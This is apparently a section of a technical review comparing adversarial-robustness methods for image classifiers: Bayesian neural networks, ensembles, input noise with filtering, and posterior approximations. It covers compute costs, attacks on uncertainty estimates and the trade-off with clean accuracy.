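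A larger point network appears to work at least as well. A pass through WRN-34-10 takes roughly 20 times as much arithmetic as one through VGG16, so its 11 passes take about twice as much as the 120 passes of ten VGG16 particles. WRN-34-10 reached 55.3% under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255 without synthetic images. Interpolation gives the particles about 55% at that radius, but under a weaker test. Jin and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 scored nearly six points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, and a similar drop would put the particles well behind WRN-34-10. The comparison is rough because the training runs may differ in length.

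Extra data helps even more. A million synthetic images and twice as many epochs took a Wide ResNet of similar size from 55.3% to 63.4%, with about 1.6 times the computation. That figure excludes the computation needed to generate the images, which other researchers can reuse. Extra data also helps networks with built-in guarantees. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

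A BNN could train on the same images, but the extra data would also make it more like a point network. When the data dominate the prior, the standard deviation of a mean-field weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, so going from 50,000 images to 50 million would make it about 32 times smaller. The weight draws would then differ much less, which would reduce any robustness that depends on their differences.

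A point network has fewer ways to use extra computation when data are scarce. Doubling WRN-28-10's training on a million synthetic images from 400 to 800 epochs added only 0.6 points, about half of what the line predicts. Long adversarial training on a small dataset also causes robust overfitting, in which test accuracy under attack falls while the training loss keeps improving. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so nine times the computation might do little for a point network there. The particle method's large lead on STL-10 is therefore its best result, although most of that lead comes from the information-gain term rather than the particles alone.

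### Ensembles and random inputs

An ensemble of adversarially trained point networks is a closer comparison for the particle method, because ten members need about as many passes as ten particles. Grefenstette, Stanforth and O'Donoghue (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, found that several small networks used a computing budget more efficiently than one larger network. They trained the whole ensemble adversarially as a single model, and attributed its robustness to this joint training rather than to combining networks that were already robust. Their method closely resembles the particle method without the repulsion and the information-gain term. Comparing the two methods would show what the Bayesian part contributes.

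Two later studies also favour ensembles. One of them, *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021), found that an ensemble of five ResNet-32s was more robust on CIFAR-10 than a single ResNet-110 trained with PGD for the same time, although the ensemble was slightly larger. The approach worked only when the individual networks had a certain minimum complexity.

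In *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020), an ensemble of eight ResNet-18s trained at an $L_2$ radius of 0.22 was as robust as a single ResNet-18 trained at 0.5, and its clean accuracy was 6.4 points higher. The ensemble takes eight times as much training, but the result shows that extra computation spent on an ensemble can improve clean accuracy as well as robustness.

A defence can also randomize the images instead of the weights. Stalder and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each image and then apply a bilateral filter, which smooths the image but keeps its edges, many times in succession. They do this during both adversarial training, which uses ordinary PGD, and prediction. They tested the network with standard AutoAttack and with a version that averages gradients over the noise.

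| Network | Without noise and filter | With both, AutoAttack | With both, averaged AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 61.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, 3,000 epochs | 71.4% | 74.3% | 73.0% |

Averaging removed 1.3 to 2.4 points of the gain, so most of it remained. The gain was smallest for the largest network, though the version without noise had trained on three times as many synthetic images. Stalder and colleagues estimate that training the largest network took about 35% of the computation used for the 2024 record. A network half the size, trained for 30% as many epochs, would be expected to need closer to 15%.

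They suspect that the filter hides useful gradients from the attacker, which would explain part of the gain. However, against every further attack they tried, including one designed to bypass the filter, the networks still gained at least 5.5 points at the standard radius. If these results hold up, adding noise to the input provides more robustness than a mean-field posterior has provided, and it takes little more training than a point network needs.

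### Whether the uncertainty survives an attack

A BNN's uncertainty can be measured by how much its predictions vary across weight samples, which is impossible for a network with a single set of weights. If this uncertainty remained useful under attack, it could justify the extra computation even without higher robust accuracy. But the attacks in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* target the uncertainty directly.

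The first attack moves a predicted quantity towards a chosen target. Let $\mu(x')$ be the network's averaged label probabilities at the altered input $x'$, and $G$ the target probabilities. The attacker reduces the squared distance between them by following the gradient

$$\nabla_{x'} \|\mu(x') - G\|^2 = 2\,\big(\mu(x') - G\big)^{\top} \nabla_{x'}\mu(x').$$

Both factors are averages over the posterior, so the attack estimates them from separate sets of weight draws. Using the same draws for both would correlate their errors and bias the product. To raise the entropy, the attacker sets all ten target probabilities to 0.1.

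The second attack moves the whole predictive distribution towards a chosen one by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The gradient of this divergence contains a ratio of two averages, and a simple estimate of that ratio is biased. The attack removes the bias by combining estimates that use different numbers of draws.

The researchers attacked a variational BNN with two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained to classify MNIST digits. Its entropy was usually low on digits and higher on images of letters. Perturbations within an $L_2$ radius of 0.5 were enough to remove most of this difference. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel by less than 5 of its 255 brightness steps. When the network answered only for the images with the lowest entropy, the attack still sharply reduced its accuracy at every threshold for answering.

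Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters, and a smaller experiment with linear regression suggests why. In that experiment, the attack raised uncertainty by moving inputs away from the training data. With 1,000 training examples and two independent input variables, it could not increase the predictive variance. It succeeded when the two variables had a correlation of about 0.98, because the data barely constrained the model in one direction. High uncertainty is appropriate in such cases, since the altered input is unusual. The attacker still causes harm by making the system reject valid inputs, but accepting a letter as a digit is a more serious failure.

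The attacker does not need complete knowledge of the network. On a wine-quality task, attacks computed on a BNN with a different architecture worked almost as well as white-box attacks. Attacks computed on a BNN trained on a third of the data were weaker but still effective.

Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in BNNs trained with HMC, function-space inference and other methods. Simple attacks made the networks reject ordinary images instead of unfamiliar ones. They also cite Tramèr's 2022 proof that a robust detector of adversarial examples can be converted, though not efficiently, into a robust classifier. Detection is therefore not an easy way to avoid the difficulty of robust classification.

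None of these networks was adversarially trained. The best available measurements for BNNs that were are the negative log-likelihoods that Arce and colleagues reported under PGD on MNIST. Their best training-time defence scored 2.88, which is worse than the 2.30 a network would score by giving every digit a probability of 0.1.

The best defence still classified 70% of the attacked images correctly, so its errors must have been extremely confident. If the correct answers contributed almost nothing to the score, the 30% of wrong answers averaged about 9.6 each, which corresponds to a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 for the true label. Adversarial training had greatly improved the uncertainty estimates, since the undefended BNN scored 16.33, but they were still not trustworthy under attack. A simple correction after training, such as dividing all the logits by a constant, might reduce the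 overconfidence, and it would work for a point network too.

### Less costly ways to keep a posterior

One compromise is to make only the last layer random, so that the draws share all the earlier computation. At each attack step, the network runs forwards once, computes a gradient at the last layer for every draw, and backpropagates only their average to the input. Ten-step PGD averaged over ten draws would take about 11 passes per update instead of 101, but only about 5,000 of ResNet-18's 11 million weights would be random.

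The disadvantage is that every draw uses the same features. If an attacker changes a picture of a dog so that the earlier layers produce the features of a cat, all the draws are likely to classify it as a cat. Random weights in the first layers would give the draws different features, but each draw would then need its own pass through the rest of the network.

The low-rank additions that Pham and colleagues train for large models save memory. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the thin matrices contain 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% of the original. Each particle still changes the computation throughout the network and needs a complete pass, so the additions would save few passes in adversarial training.

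Another approach, used in Wang and Diao's boundary correction, adds a Bayesian defence to a network that is already trained. This is attractive when someone else trained the network. But an attacker with full access can still compute gradients through the combined system, so training the defence against such attacks requires passes through both the original network and the added part.

Finally, a developer could replace the stored samples with a generator, a second network trained to turn random noise into new sets of weights resembling posterior samples. This does not necessarily save memory. A hundred samples of ResNet-18 take about 4.4 gigabytes. A generator that produces all 11 million weights directly from a last hidden layer of 100 neurons needs 1.1 billion weights of its own, which take the same space. Generating the weights in smaller pieces would reduce this, but each generated draw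 would still need its own pass in every attack step and every prediction. Training one network to imitate the averaged prediction would reduce prediction to a single pass, but that network would be a point network and would need its own adversarial training or testing.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on clean images. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The average drop in clean accuracy was 7.6 points for $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10 it was 3.5. About half the comparisons used a similar architecture because no figure was available for the same one. With exact matches only, the drop on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points.

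More data and better training reduce the loss of clean accuracy. In the table of point networks, clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 93.7% as robust accuracy rose from 55.3% to 73.7%. Huang and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of WRN-34-10 to 89.2% and its robust accuracy to 57.7% without synthetic images, by training its internal features to match those of a diffusion model. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one has the smallest loss relative to the best ordinary network, at 4.3 points.

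How much the loss of clean accuracy matters depends on how often attacks occur. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 94.8% of clean images correctly and none under attack. If a share $p$ of all inputs is attacked, its overall accuracy is $94.8(1-p)$ per cent. The current leader is more accurate overall than this ordinary network when $p$ exceeds 1.6%, and the WRN-34-10 trained without synthetic images is more accurate only when $p$ exceeds about 16%.

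By the same calculation, Adv-BNN compares better with the point networks than it does on robust accuracy alone. On STL-10 at a radius of 0.035, it classified 59.9% of clean images and 30.3% of attacked ones correctly. The original point network scored 63.2% and 27.4%, and Zimmermann's retuned one scored 53.9% and 30.6%. The original point network has the highest overall accuracy when fewer than about 53% of inputs are attacked, and the retuned one does when more than about 95% are. Between those shares, Adv-BNN is the most accurate of the three, but a point network with intermediate settings might match it.
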